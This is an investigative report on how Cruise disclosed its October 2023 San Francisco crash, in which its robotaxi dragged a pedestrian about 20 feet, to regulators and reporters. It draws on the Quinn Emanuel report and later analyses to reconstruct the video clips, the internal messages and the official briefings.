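# How Cruise disclosed its October 2023 pedestrian crash to regulators and the press

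## The crash, the regulators and the video clips

Cruise was a San Francisco company that ran driverless taxis. On the night of 2 October 2023, another car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped momentarily, and then dragged her about 20 feet underneath it. Over the next day, Cruise staff briefed federal, state and city officials and gave statements to reporters, but they never volunteered that the car had dragged her.

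The dispute ever since has been over whether Cruise hid the dragging or failed to explain footage it was willing to show. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, maintained that the footage it saw ended at the car's first stop and that it learned the rest from another agency. Several Cruise employees at that meeting said the DMV had seen the complete recording, but Cruise conceded that nobody had explained the end of it to the officials. Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. In the report that Cruise (2024) then filed with a second California regulator, the firm concluded that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead officials. Ten months later Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving a federal agency a false record with intent to impede or influence its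 investigation, as the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The two outcomes are hard to reconcile, although the charge concerned one written report and the law firm was judging everything Cruise had told regulators.

### The crash

Cruise commissioned the engineering firm Exponent to reconstruct the crash from the car's data, and the analysis is an appendix to the Quinn Emanuel report. At about 9:29 p.m., a Nissan Sentra with a human driver and a driverless Cruise car were waiting side by side at a red light at 5th and Market Streets. The light turned green and both drove through. Meanwhile, a woman had stepped into the far crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's, and the Nissan hit her at about 21.7 mph without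 braking. It carried her on its hood and roof for 1.7 seconds before she fell into the Cruise car's lane. The Nissan's driver fled.

The pedestrian landed 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. The car began braking only a quarter of a second before impact, slowing from 19.1 mph to 18.6 mph. Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, and the police report put most of the fault on the Nissan's driver.

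The car then ran over her with its left front wheel and came to a stop 1.78 seconds after first contact, but the stop lasted less than a tenth of a second. Cruise had programmed its cars to respond to a collision partly according to where on the car the impact occurred. In this case a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, while a side impact led to a milder response in which the car first tried to get out of traffic. Just before the collision, the car's laser sensors picked up only the woman's raised leg, which was bent toward the next lane, and the software wrongly placed her at the side of the car. The car therefore began a pullover maneuver, a programmed move to the roadside. It was already in the outermost lane, where the maneuver should have ended, but a labeling error in its map kept the software from registering this.

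The car reached 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet. It might have gone much farther. Cruise's engineers found that the software allowed a pullover of up to 100 feet, according to software engineer Dan Luu's detailed published notes on the Quinn Emanuel report. The car stopped early because one wheel was turning against the woman's leg, and the system mistook the mismatch in wheel speeds for a sensor fault. It came to rest 8.8 seconds after first contact. Firefighters lifted it off her with heavy rescue tools.

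Cruise gave much the same explanation in a January 2024 blog post, so the mechanics are not in dispute. How the blame divides depends on how much of the crash an account covers. In an account that ends at the first stop, the hit-and-run driver is at fault and the driverless car could hardly have done better. The next seven seconds also show a defect in Cruise's software, since an attentive human driver, in Exponent's view, would have noticed the impact and stayed put.

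### Cruise and its regulators

General Motors had bought Cruise in 2016 and held about 79 percent of it, though Quinn Emanuel found that the company largely ran itself. Cruise began driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and started charging for them in June 2022. By autumn 2023 it also had permits in Phoenix, was pursuing Austin, and wanted a larger fleet in San Francisco. Its head of government affairs was due to meet the DMV's director about that expansion on 3 October, the morning after the crash.

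A company needs permission from two state bodies to sell driverless rides in California. The DMV decides whether the cars may be on the road. It issues separate permits for testing and deployment, and it can suspend a testing permit immediately on safety grounds, as it did to Cruise on 24 October 2023. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses the passenger service. The third regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is federal and oversees vehicle safety defects nationwide. It can demand information and open investigations that may lead to recalls.

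These regulators did not all receive the same written reports. The DMV has a crash form with space for a narrative, but Cruise interpreted the rules as requiring it only for cars operating under a testing permit, and the car in the crash was operating under a deployment permit. The only form Cruise sent the DMV covered insurance. On 3 October, the DMV therefore depended heavily on what Cruise chose to tell and show it about the crash.

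Cruise staff also used a term from the DMV's rules in their briefings. A driverless car that gets into trouble must reach a "minimal risk condition" (MRC), a low-risk state such as a safe stop, and this car attempted the pullover maneuver to reach one. A specialist who heard that the car had "gone to an MRC" after the collision could infer that it had tried to pull over, but no one could tell from the phrase that a woman was under the car at the time.

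NHTSA, by contrast, did require a written account. Its Standing General Order, which dates from 2021, obliges companies to report crashes of automated cars. NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) was the version in force that October. Where the automated system was engaged within 30 seconds of a crash and the crash involved a pedestrian, the company had one calendar day from learning of it to file a report, and had to file an updated one on the tenth day. If material new information came in, a further update was due by the fifteenth of the following month. Quinn Emanuel calls these the 1-Day, 10-Day and 30-Day Reports. (NHTSA has since replaced the first two with a single five-day report.)

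Each report includes a narrative, and NHTSA's September 2024 *Consent Order* with Cruise quotes the instruction for it, "Provide a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A second movement after the car's first stop would seem to belong in that description. Under the order, a company that lacks some of the facts at the deadline must file what it has and update it later, and every update must be complete in itself, without referring to earlier filings. A company that failed to respond "timely, fully, or truthfully" risked civil penalties of up to $26,315 per violation per day at the 2023 rates.

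### Six clips of the same crash

Cruise had six recordings of the crash by the time its briefings began on the morning of 3 October, though people on both sides of the dispute have spoken of "the video" as if there were only one. The list below combines the times and descriptions in the Quinn Emanuel report with those in Luu's notes.

| Clip | When Cruise had it | What it shows | Where it stops |
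|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 9:29 p.m., 2 October | Low-resolution view of the moments just after the collision, in four panes, with sound | Before the car's final stop |
| 14 seconds | 9:32 p.m., 2 October | The Nissan hitting the pedestrian and throwing her into the Cruise car's path, and the Cruise car hitting her; nine panes, no sound | Before the dragging |
| 21 seconds (Media Video) | 10:04 p.m., 2 October | Part of the 14-second clip, slowed down, in four panes | At or just before the Cruise car's impact |
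| 4 seconds | 1:06 a.m., 3 October | The Nissan hitting the pedestrian, from one camera | Before the Cruise car's impact |
| 12 seconds | 3:21 a.m., 3 October | The Nissan hitting the pedestrian and her landing in front of the Cruise car; nine panes | Before the Cruise car's impact |
| 45 seconds (Full Video) | 6:28 a.m., 3 October | The whole sequence, from nine cameras, no sound | After the dragging |

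Only the Full Video shows the dragging from start to finish. The 4-second clip that chief executive Kyle Vogt cut, the 12-second clip that government affairs staff requested and the Media Video all come from the 14-second recording, which ends too early to show the dragging. Quinn Emanuel says in one passage that the Media Video ends just before the Cruise car's impact and in another that it ends at the point of impact. Either way, a reporter who watched it would not have seen what the car did next.

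Nobody who prepared a clip during the night could have cut out the dragging, because they had no footage of it. The Full Video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not alert staff until 6:28 a.m., when it had finished uploading all of the car's data. Anyone at Cruise who used a shorter clip after that was choosing it over one that showed the whole event.

Viewers have to watch even the Full Video closely to notice the dragging. The video is silent, and the dragging appears in one of its nine panes, a left-side view in which the woman's feet and lower legs stay visible until the car stops.

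### The people, and where the inside story comes from

Vogt ran the company, and Gil West was chief operating officer. Jeff Bleich was chief legal officer, and NHTSA had addressed Cruise's copy of the Standing General Order to him. David Estrada, a senior vice president, headed government affairs. Under him, Prashanthi Raman, vice president for global government affairs, handled much of the day-to-day contact with the DMV. Aaron McLear ran communications and had the main say in what to tell reporters. Matt Wood, an engineer and the director of systems integrity, was the only person at all four 3 October meetings where Cruise meant to show officials the video, and he played it from his own computer each time.

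Most of what outsiders know about Cruise's decisions comes from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The firm started work on 25 October 2023, the day after the DMV's suspension, and delivered its report to the boards of Cruise and General Motors in January 2024. Its lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents, including emails, texts and Slack messages, and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators.

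The companies that paid for the report had a lot at stake. Federal prosecutors were already investigating, and General Motors hoped that admitting to poor leadership would help get its cars back on the road, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess in Bid to Resume Rides* (2024). That is a reason to be wary of the report's conclusions, but less so of its raw material, which includes many messages that embarrass Cruise's leaders. A legal critique from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) makes roughly this distinction. It calls the details on Cruise's dealings with reporters "compelling" but complains that the report's conclusions are too soft. It argues that Cruise misled the public, and at some point did so intentionally.

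The report is most reliable where it rests on time-stamped messages, such as those showing when senior staff learned of the dragging. It is less reliable on what officials saw in the meetings, because it relies heavily on the memories of Cruise employees and has no DMV or NHTSA official's account to compare with them. A forensic check of Wood's computer could not establish which clip he had played to the DMV. Similarly, Cruise's incident database recorded who had opened it, but not who had looked at the photographs from the scene.

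Some witnesses were also unavailable. Cruise laid off nearly a quarter of its workforce in December 2023, while the investigation was under way. Quinn Emanuel did not interview four contractors who had been at the scene, or two of the remote operators whom Cruise's own staff had questioned in October. It did not consider these interviews essential, given its other evidence. That seems fair for the meetings of 3 October, which are documented in notes and messages. It is less convincing on who knew about the dragging on the night of the crash, because these were the people closest to the car.

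## What Cruise knew overnight and what it told the press

### Before Cruise's leaders knew

Contractors were the first to see signs of the dragging. Some worked in a control room in Scottsdale, Arizona, which had live video and sound from the car within seconds of the collision. Cruise's staff interviewed these remote operators on 10 and 12 October. One remembered the pedestrian landing on the car's hood and said "you could see and hear the bumps". Another had seen that the car "was already pulling over to the side". In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) infers that the control room staff seem to have known of the dragging almost immediately. The remarks don't quite establish that, since neither operator mentioned a woman under the moving car, but a manager who heard both accounts that night would have had good reason to ask whether the car had dragged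 her.

Quinn Emanuel found no sign that any manager asked before the October interviews. Fortune reporter Jessica Mathews spoke to an agent who was on shift in the control room for her article *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup* (2024). Colleagues were passing around the 14-second clip, and the agent went for a walk because it was so "hard to watch". Nobody at Cruise ever contacted the agent about the crash.

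Another contractor, who was at the scene, took more than 100 photographs and videos. He saw blood and pieces of skin two to three car lengths from where the car had finally stopped, and he photographed the trail of blood on the street. He told Quinn Emanuel that he had some understanding of the dragging. Cruise had him bring in his phone instead of posting the pictures to the usual Slack channel, and he thought this was to protect the woman's privacy. The pictures reached the company's incident database at 2:23 a.m.

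Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee knew of the dragging on the night of 2 October. That finding may not cover the remote operators, who were contractors, as Koopman points out about a similar sentence in the report. Two interviewees recalled talk of the dragging on the company's emergency video call but couldn't name the speakers. One of them said this was before his shift ended at 4:00 a.m., which would fit a conversation that began with an engineer's message at 3:45.

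That video call and its Slack channel were Cruise's "war room". It started with about 20 people because Cruise had first rated the crash a minor collision. At 11:31 p.m. the company raised the rating to its highest level and paged up to 200 more. The group was supposed to work out what had happened and what to do next, but it soon focused almost entirely on the news coverage.

Cruise had good reason to complain about that coverage. The fire department had announced that rescuers found a woman "pinned beneath an autonomous vehicle" without mentioning the Nissan, and the first articles blamed only the Cruise car. Cruise had had video proving otherwise since 9:32 p.m. Its staff already resented the press, and former employees told Mathews that some colleagues took negative stories personally. The crash drew 165 pieces of coverage and more than 2,500 social media mentions, the biggest spike Cruise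 had recorded for any incident. At 11:50 p.m. Estrada, the head of government affairs, complained to his deputy, Raman, that Cruise was "so afraid of releasing an exonerating video". She replied that "we are drowning".

Vogt, the chief executive, joined around midnight and chose the camera angles for the press at a 12:15 a.m. meeting with more than 140 invitees. Attendees said he wanted to release only the four seconds in which the Nissan hits the woman, to avoid showing her "traumatic" and "disturbing" injuries. One witness recalled him insisting that "nothing would be shared or done" with the media without his approval, but wasn't sure whether he said this then or at a 6:45 a.m. meeting. The timing matters because by 6:45 Vogt had heard that the car moved again. Quinn Emanuel thought the earlier meeting more likely, given when the statement and the video went out.

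Vogt sent his 4-second cut to Estrada and Bleich, the chief legal officer, at 1:06 a.m. Six minutes later Raman asked Wood, the engineer, for a clip to use with policymakers, showing only "the impact and the person landing in front of us". Estrada wanted officials to see Vogt's cut first, to "establish clear fault of human driver", and then the wider scene. They had no footage of the dragging yet, but they knew the Cruise car had also hit the woman, and both clips left that out. Eric Danko, who handled federal affairs, told Wood at 5:58 a.m. that NHTSA would want to see the Cruise car's impact. Quinn Emanuel concluded that officials probably saw neither clip.

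Cruise also wrote two texts for the press that night. One was a public statement, posted at 12:53 a.m., which Vogt and McLear, the communications chief, edited heavily, according to Luu's notes. CBS News' *Cruise defends safety record after woman pinned under self-driving taxi* quotes it as saying that the Nissan's impact "launched the pedestrian directly in front of the AV" (the autonomous vehicle), which "then braked aggressively to minimize the impact", and that "at the request of the police the AV was kept in place". The statement closed with "heartfelt concern" for the woman and a promise to help police find the driver, according to Silicon Republic's *Cruise robotaxi pins down US hit-and-run victim*. The account was flattering even about the part Cruise knew of, since the car had slowed by only half a mile per hour before it hit her. The car was "kept in place" after its final stop,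 but readers who knew nothing of the dragging would naturally have taken the phrase to mean that the car had stayed where it hit her.

The other text was a set of bullet points for reporters to use "on background", meaning without naming the speaker. Staff drafted it at 12:16 a.m. and wrote that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". They didn't know at the time that this was wrong.

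### From the 3:45 a.m. message to the leadership meeting

Wood finished Raman's clip at 3:21 a.m. At 3:45 he told the war room's Slack channel about the second movement. He had noticed in the control room's data from the car that, after stopping almost level with the Nissan, it "drives forward another 1-2 car lengths". A colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the car while it moved, and Wood answered, "I believe so". The channel had 77 employees in it, but it is unclear how many were reading it at that hour.

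More than 100 people attended the crisis meeting at 6:00 a.m., including McLear, chief operating officer West, and staff from the legal, government affairs and engineering teams. At 6:17 an engineer who had joined late messaged Wood to ask whether anyone had brought up the car's movement. "Not yet. I will raise," Wood replied, and he did. At 6:25 West told Vogt and five other senior leaders that the car had "moved 1-2 vehicle lengths", but he did not mention that a woman was underneath. In response, Vogt proposed simulating what a Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's position, which he thought "might be quite powerful". West liked the idea and suspected that a Cruise car would never have hit her. Both men seem to have still been thinking about how to show that the Nissan was to blame.

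The link to the Full Video reached the war room at 6:28, and the dragging came up when the senior leadership team met at 6:45. "We knew the vehicle came to a stop, then accelerated again," one participant told Quinn Emanuel. Vogt, McLear and others discussed amending what Cruise had told the press, but decided to leave the statement unchanged and not to show reporters the Full Video. One interviewee said the reason was a fear that "we would lose credibility by editing a previously agreed upon statement".

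At 7:29 a.m. McLear confirmed the decision in a Slack channel of more than 50 communications, legal and government affairs staff. A colleague replied that the team would keep screen-sharing the original clip and linked to the Media Video. In a separate exchange, an employee described the leaders as "leaning towards not sharing unless we're backed into a corner".

At 6:56, while the leaders were still meeting, an engineer wrote in the war room that the car had traveled about 7 meters with the pedestrian underneath. He added that anyone with Cruise's footage up to the collision could work out the distance by comparing that footage with a bystander's video on social media, which showed where the car ended up.

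At least 109 people attended one or both of the early meetings, but Quinn Emanuel found that Bleich and Raman still did not know about the dragging when they went into briefings with officials later that day.

### What reporters saw and heard

After the leadership meeting, and well into the afternoon of 3 October, communications staff screen-shared the Media Video with outlets including CBS News, SFGate, KRON4, KPIX and Crain's Business. Reporters could watch it but not publish it. The Los Angeles Times turned down the offer because of that condition (*Cruise sidelines entire U.S. robotaxi fleet to focus on rebuilding 'public trust'*, 2023).

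Over the same hours, Cruise told Forbes, CNBC, ABC News Digital, Engadget, Jalopnik and The Register that the car had come to a "complete stop". CNBC reported at 8:51 a.m. that the car "immediately came to a stop". ABC attributed the "complete stop" claim to Cruise at 9:48, and Engadget published a version of it at 10:14. By then, according to Quinn Emanuel, senior members of Cruise's communications team knew that the car had moved forward after hitting the pedestrian.

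Journalists gave different accounts of where the footage ended. CBS News described the Nissan hitting the woman and throwing her into the Cruise car's path, and nothing after that. TechCrunch also saw the Cruise car brake and then run over her. The San Francisco Chronicle reported that the video shown to its two reporters cut off after the Cruise car struck her, as Mission Local (2023) relayed, and that Cruise did not mention the dragging to them. The Los Angeles Times, which had not watched the clip, wrote that it ended with the car motionless.

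Several of these accounts are hard to reconcile with the Media Video, which Quinn Emanuel describes as ending at or just before the Cruise car's impact. Some reporters may have seen the 14-second recording or a different cut of it. None of them described seeing the dragging, so the uncertainty about which clip they saw doesn't help Cruise much.

Cruise's partial account shaped what reporters and their experts focused on. The Truth About Cars' *Pedestrian Trapped Under Cruise Vehicle in San Francisco* observed at the time that many outlets had accepted Cruise's version after seeing its footage. CBS News consulted Robert Sumwalt, a former chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, who said that "the real question" was whether a human driver could have detected the woman sooner. That was a sensible question about the first collision, and Cruise was willing to discuss it. A spokesperson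 told the network that the car had detected her both before and after the Nissan hit her. But according to Koopman's timeline, drawn from the Exponent analysis, the car lost track of her two seconds before it hit her and recognized her only intermittently after that. Cruise had not told reporters that the car then drove on with her underneath, so they had no reason to ask why it did.

### Cruise's reasons for saying no more

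Cruise's conduct is partly defensible. Its first public task was to correct a false story while the driver who had caused the crash was still at large. Jalopnik's *Cruise Didn't Tell Anyone That A Woman Was Dragged 20 Feet* reprints a later statement in which the company said its top priority was getting officials what they needed "to apprehend the criminal in this situation". The footage was also distressing, and a decent company might well refuse to show reporters a badly injured woman under its car.

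McLear also argued in a Slack message that "we have no obligation to share anything with the press". He believed that Cruise had given regulators and investigators everything. Quinn Emanuel acknowledged that governments can require more disclosure than reporters can. The worry about credibility had some basis, since a company that rewrites its statement within hours invites doubt about the rest of it, and Cruise was already struggling to get the Nissan into press coverage.

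These considerations gave Cruise reason to show the Nissan's collision, and perhaps to withhold the rest of the footage, but not to tell reporters that the car had stopped at once. Cruise could have made its point about the Nissan without that claim, and it could have described the dragging in a few words without showing the footage. The claim was in private talking points, so staff could have deleted it without changing the public statement, although outlets that had already printed it would have needed a correction.

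Bryant Walker Smith, an expert on automated-vehicle law, responds to McLear's argument in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (2024) by pointing out that Cruise had already shared something with the press. A company with no duty to speak may still have a duty to correct what it has said, and Smith calls the uncorrected statement "a lie by omission". The car did stop after the impact, but for less than a tenth of a second, and reporters understandably took Cruise's statement to mean that the car had stayed put.

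The 6:45 meeting shows that Cruise's leaders chose to leave out the dragging. It is less clear that they chose to keep the "complete stop" line, because Quinn Emanuel records no discussion of it at the meeting, and staff may have kept working from an old document. That could excuse a junior press officer for a few hours, but it is a poor excuse for the senior staff who knew the facts and let the line go out all day. When the law firm's findings came out in January 2024, Cruise acknowledged that it had failed to update the statement or share the full video once it knew, and repeated the firm's explanation that it had a "myopic focus" on the early coverage.

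Cruise also had a less creditable motive for its silence. McLear advised against updating reporters because he wanted to avoid another news cycle. Koopman argues that Cruise's reluctance to share bad news with regulators and the press harmed the company more than the crash did.

### The fleet, the war room and the Forbes inquiry

Cruise's engineers spent the morning of 3 October working out what the car had done after its first stop. They presented a chart of its movements to the crisis team at 12:05 p.m. and to the senior leaders at 12:40. Both groups now had a full analysis to act on, even if Wood's early message had seemed too tentative. The press team still did not change what it told reporters.

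Vogt reportedly said at the second meeting that it was good the car had stopped after 20 feet. The safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix to help the cars detect pedestrians underneath them or beyond the area right around them. Vogt and West said no, arguing that the data did not justify it given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt called the crash an "edge case". Koopman thinks that grounding the fleet could have earned Cruise some credibility with regulators. It would also have been hard to do without telling the public why.

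By 6:05 p.m. Vogt and West had decided to close the war room, less than 24 hours after the worst crash in the company's history. One employee told Mathews that people were "livid". Some staff proposed that a smaller group from communications, engineering and regulatory affairs keep meeting. Bleich supported the idea, but nobody carried it out, so Cruise had no regular meeting where someone might have compared its public account with its engineers' findings.

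At 10:46 a.m. on 5 October, a Forbes reporter told Cruise that Aaron Peskin, president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, understood that the car had dragged the woman 20 feet or more. The reporter quoted Cruise's "complete stop" statement and asked to view the video in person to see which account was right.

Most of the earlier reasons for silence were weak by this point. The Nissan's role was widely known. The reporter was asking to look at the footage, not to publish it, and Cruise could have answered his question in words without editing its old statement. After internal discussion, the company decided not to answer, again because it feared a new round of coverage. It revised its messaging to say that it no longer shared video with the media and had nothing to add to its original statement.

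Forbes published the story at 10:31 a.m. on 6 October, apparently the first public report of the dragging. Mathews recounts that in the story, Peskin accused Cruise of "telling a half truth".

Even then, the "complete stop" line stayed in the talking points for another week. On 13 October, a communications employee who was about to send them to another reporter asked the legal team about the line. "I don't think we can say this," a lawyer replied. Wood, who had reported the second movement ten days earlier, agreed, saying he "would not recommend stating this given the sensitivity", and Cruise removed the line.

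## The briefings of 3 October and the dispute over the video

### Letting the video "speak for itself"

Cruise briefed officials on 3 October the way it usually did after an incident. Someone would summarize what had happened, Wood would share his screen and play the video, and the team would wait for questions. Employees told Quinn Emanuel that "the video speaks for itself." This approach let officials see the footage without the company's interpretation, but it left them to discover the dragging on their own. To do so, they would need a clear picture, have to be watching the right one of nine silent panes, and have to ask about what they saw.

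More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before the briefings began, but some of the people planning the briefings were still focused on the Nissan. At 8:17 a.m. Estrada told Raman and Bleich that he wanted to show the DMV two videos, apparently Vogt's 4-second cut of the Nissan followed by the Full Video. Bleich agreed. Eleven minutes later Estrada emailed a summary of the crash to Steve Gordon, the DMV's director. Vice's *Cruise Exec Omitted Pedestrian Dragging in Summary of Self-Driving Car Incident* quotes the email, which mentioned the Cruise car "making impact" with the pedestrian but not the dragging. Estrada may not have known about the dragging. He belonged to the Slack channel where Wood had reported the second movement, but he doesn't seem to have attended either of the early meetings.

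The team briefing NHTSA certainly knew that the car had moved after the impact. When Cruise offered a meeting, the agency had replied with a list of topics, including how the car moved "following impact" and whether the car or its remote operators could tell that someone was trapped underneath. Six employees met at 9:05 a.m. to prepare. According to one attendee's notes, Alicia Fenrick, the deputy general counsel, called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly" and something "we are going to need to explain". The team discussed "where we end the video" and chose the Full Video so that nobody could accuse Cruise of "hiding the ball".

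They also drafted an answer for Wood in case NHTSA asked why the car had moved after stopping. It was that the impact had triggered a collision response, and the car was designed to pull out of its lane. The notes include advice against calling the collision "minor", which was how the car's software had classed it. Fenrick prepared to say that Cruise had "not identified a fault in AV response". These preparations are good evidence that the team expected to discuss the dragging. They also make the team's later silence harder to excuse, because NHTSA had already asked by email how the car moved after the impact.

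### Five contacts in one day

| Officials | What Cruise played | What failed | What Cruise said | What officials asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office, 10:05 a.m. | Full Video, twice | Internet connection | Overview of the crash, nothing about the dragging | Nothing about the dragging |
| NHTSA, 10:30 a.m. | Full Video, two or three times | Picture froze or went blank; Wood once paused it and didn't resume | Overview, nothing about the dragging | Whether remote operators and sensors could detect a trapped pedestrian |
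| DMV and California Highway Patrol, 11:30 a.m. | Full Video, according to most Cruise accounts; the DMV disagrees | Internet connection, according to Cruise staff | Overview, and possibly that the car went to an MRC | To see the video again, to understand the pedestrian's behavior |
| CPUC, by phone, about 12:30 p.m. | Nothing | No video call; the two sides disagree on whether Cruise offered the video | Talking points that left out the dragging | Whether the car had a passenger |
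| City transport, police and fire officials, 3:30 p.m. | Full Video, up to six times | Nothing | Confirmed the movement when asked | Whether the car had moved with the woman underneath |

Quinn Emanuel puts the first meeting at 9:05 in one passage and 10:05 in another. The later time is more likely, since Wood was helping to prepare for NHTSA at 9:05. Raman said she and the mayor's transport adviser both noticed the car move again. The adviser didn't ask about the dragging. Raman said she didn't yet know about it, and she didn't ask Wood why the car had moved because she had another call and then the DMV meeting.

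At the NHTSA meeting, Wood's home connection kept interrupting the video. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California accepts that Cruise tried to show the dragging and that technical difficulties stopped that part from playing. Andrew Rubenstein, a Cruise lawyer who attended, knew that the regulators had missed it. He told a colleague that the meeting had gone "as well as it could", but that the video "cut out before the vehicle started moving again after initial brake", and he expected NHTSA to have questions once it had the complete file. Cruise sent NHTSA the Full Video at 1:40 p.m., after the agency supplied an upload link, but Quinn Emanuel reports no accompanying explanation of the dragging.

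Two of Wood's answers could have misled the agency further. According to the meeting notes, a regulator asked whether remote operators could detect that the pedestrian was trapped, and then whether the sensors could. Wood said yes to both. Exponent later found that the car had briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked her after hitting her, so the second answer was at best overstated. Someone also said that nobody should move a car while a person is trapped under it. Attendees disagree about whether Wood or a regulator said this first, and the remark was probably about firefighters needing the car to stay still during the rescue. Nobody added that the car had already moved with her underneath. By 23 October, when Cruise faced a DMV suspension, Fenrick was worried enough to tell Rubenstein that Bleich should hear about the comment.

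Danko, who handled federal affairs, defended the briefing, arguing that NHTSA could have asked questions in the meeting or after receiving the video. On 12 October a NHTSA official told a Cruise employee that the company had been "quite upfront", according to the employee's message to colleagues. But a day later a NHTSA official complained that Cruise had not disclosed the movement on 3 October, and that the agency had learned of it only by watching the video.

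The plan worked as intended at the afternoon meeting with city officials. Estrada had been reluctant to share video with the transport agency, whose representative he thought was "only capable of looking for fault on us", but colleagues persuaded the team to show it. The dragging was not on the agenda. This time the connection held, and a fire official soon asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again. The officials had Wood replay the video several times. "This car moves with the woman underneath it, is that what we are seeing?" one asked, and Cruise said yes. Two of the four Cruise employees on the call were also seeing the Full Video for the first time. One described the second movement as a "jolt of lightning" and another found it "very obvious".

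### What the DMV saw

Of the briefings, the DMV meeting had the least preparation on the most important point, the dragging of the pedestrian. In a twenty-minute session beforehand, the team drafted answers to 11 likely questions, none about the dragging, although both Fenrick and Wood had discussed it two hours earlier. Bleich and Estrada skipped this session but sat with Gordon in Cruise's offices for the briefing. Six more Cruise employees and eight officials from the DMV and the highway patrol joined remotely.

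The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the footage the department saw "ended with the AV's initial stop". Cruise's main evidence against this is the memory of its staff. Quinn Emanuel writes that all but one of the Cruise attendees said the DMV was shown the Full Video. A few pages later, it reports only that several believed the DMV had seen the whole recording at least once, while others couldn't remember which video Wood had played or whether the officials could see the dragging. Bleich couldn't settle the question because he had been watching the DMV's reactions instead of the screen.

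Wood checked his media player's history and reported that it listed only the 45-second file. But he couldn't remember whether he had used the media player or a web browser, and the history couldn't show how much of the file the DMV saw. Cruise's forensic analysts confirmed only that Wood had the Full Video and other versions on his computer, and that he had shared his screen for more than 20 minutes.

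Cruise's conduct toward other agencies that day also counts in its favor. It sent NHTSA the Full Video two hours after the DMV meeting and played it for the city that afternoon, so it would have had little reason to hide it only from the DMV. Bleich made this argument to colleagues on the day of the suspension.

The DMV and highway patrol officials, however, remembered not seeing the full recording, and one Cruise attendee agreed with them. The meeting's agenda linked to the 12-second clip, not the Full Video. The officials' account deserves weight because several of them gave it, though they had discussed the matter among themselves by the time they confronted Cruise on 16 October. Ashlyn Kong, a CPUC analyst, recalls in *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause* (Kong, 2023) that DMV staff said on 11 October they wanted a longer video than Cruise had shared so far. This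 supports their account less than it seems to, because the DMV had by then asked for footage running well beyond the 45 seconds of the Full Video.

The 14-second recording matches the DMV's description better than the 12-second clip or Vogt's 4-second cut, which both end too early. It shows the Cruise car's impact but not the dragging, so it must end within about two seconds of the impact. It also has nine panes. When Cruise showed the DMV a six-camera video on 13 October, an official reportedly objected that it was not the one they had seen and asked for "the 9 camera view". Quinn Emanuel found no sign that Cruise had shown the DMV either of the shorter clips, but did not consider the 14-second recording in its discussion of the meeting.

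The Full Video would also match if it froze or went blank around the first stop. That seems the most likely explanation, though no direct evidence settles the question. The same computer had failed at that point in the video during the NHTSA briefing an hour earlier, and Rubenstein's description of that failure closely resembles the DMV's account of its own meeting. Wood apologized to Raman for "bandwidth issues" as soon as the DMV call ended. The first stop was so brief that officials whose picture froze there would have had no hint that anything followed.

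This explanation has difficulties. According to the meeting notes, which don't mention connection trouble, Wood played the video "a couple times", and one Cruise employee wrote on 16 October that the glitches had not affected "the last part". If that is right, the officials were shown the dragging and missed it. Some Cruise attendees suggested that shocked officials had looked away or put their heads in their hands. That could explain why one or two people missed it, but hardly the whole group, given how quickly the city officials noticed the movement that afternoon.

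### Relief, and the failure to go back

After the meeting, some people at Cruise seem to have been glad that the DMV had not raised the dragging. One interviewee said an attendee had told colleagues "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask". A second described the message as "phew, DMV didn't notice" and "we dodged a bullet". In a November text, another employee claimed to have heard a participant say something similar, but he later admitted he had only heard about it from others. These accounts are all secondhand, and they could support either side of the dispute over the video, because people who thought the DMV "didn't notice" the dragging presumably believed that Cruise had shown it.

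Fenrick's message to Raman is firmer evidence of what Cruise understood. At 12:13 p.m., just after the call, Raman asked Fenrick for her thoughts. Fenrick complained about the DMV's questions, then said her "bigger concern" was that "no regulator has really clued in" to the car's movement after it ran the woman over. Within a quarter of an hour, a senior lawyer had therefore put in writing that the briefings had not conveyed the most important fact. Bleich said he learned of the dragging around noon, and Raman attended one or both of the midday meetings where engineers presented their chart of the car's movements. Quinn Emanuel found that nobody contacted NHTSA or the DMV to explain.

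Cruise's silence about the dragging matters more than which clip Wood played. If he played the 14-second recording, or if the picture failed, the DMV could have learned of the dragging only from a spoken explanation. Even if the Full Video played perfectly, Cruise knew by 12:13 that the officials had not noticed the dragging. Wood and Raman recalled Wood mentioning an MRC, but the meeting notes don't record it, and the term alone would not have revealed the dragging. The dragging was the clearest sign to a regulator that the cars might not be safe. Cruise kept its driverless cars in service in San Francisco for another three weeks.

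Which clip Wood played still bears on whether Cruise meant to deceive the DMV. It has little bearing on whether Cruise informed it.

### Alvarado and Kong

Cruise contacted the CPUC through a phone call from Jose Alvarado, a senior manager in government affairs, to Kong. Alvarado told Quinn Emanuel that he had offered to show her the Full Video and warned her that it was hard to watch, and that she had declined. Kong swore under penalty of perjury that he neither showed nor offered any footage, and that he told her the car had "immediately stopped and contacted remote assistance". Both agree that he did not mention the dragging.

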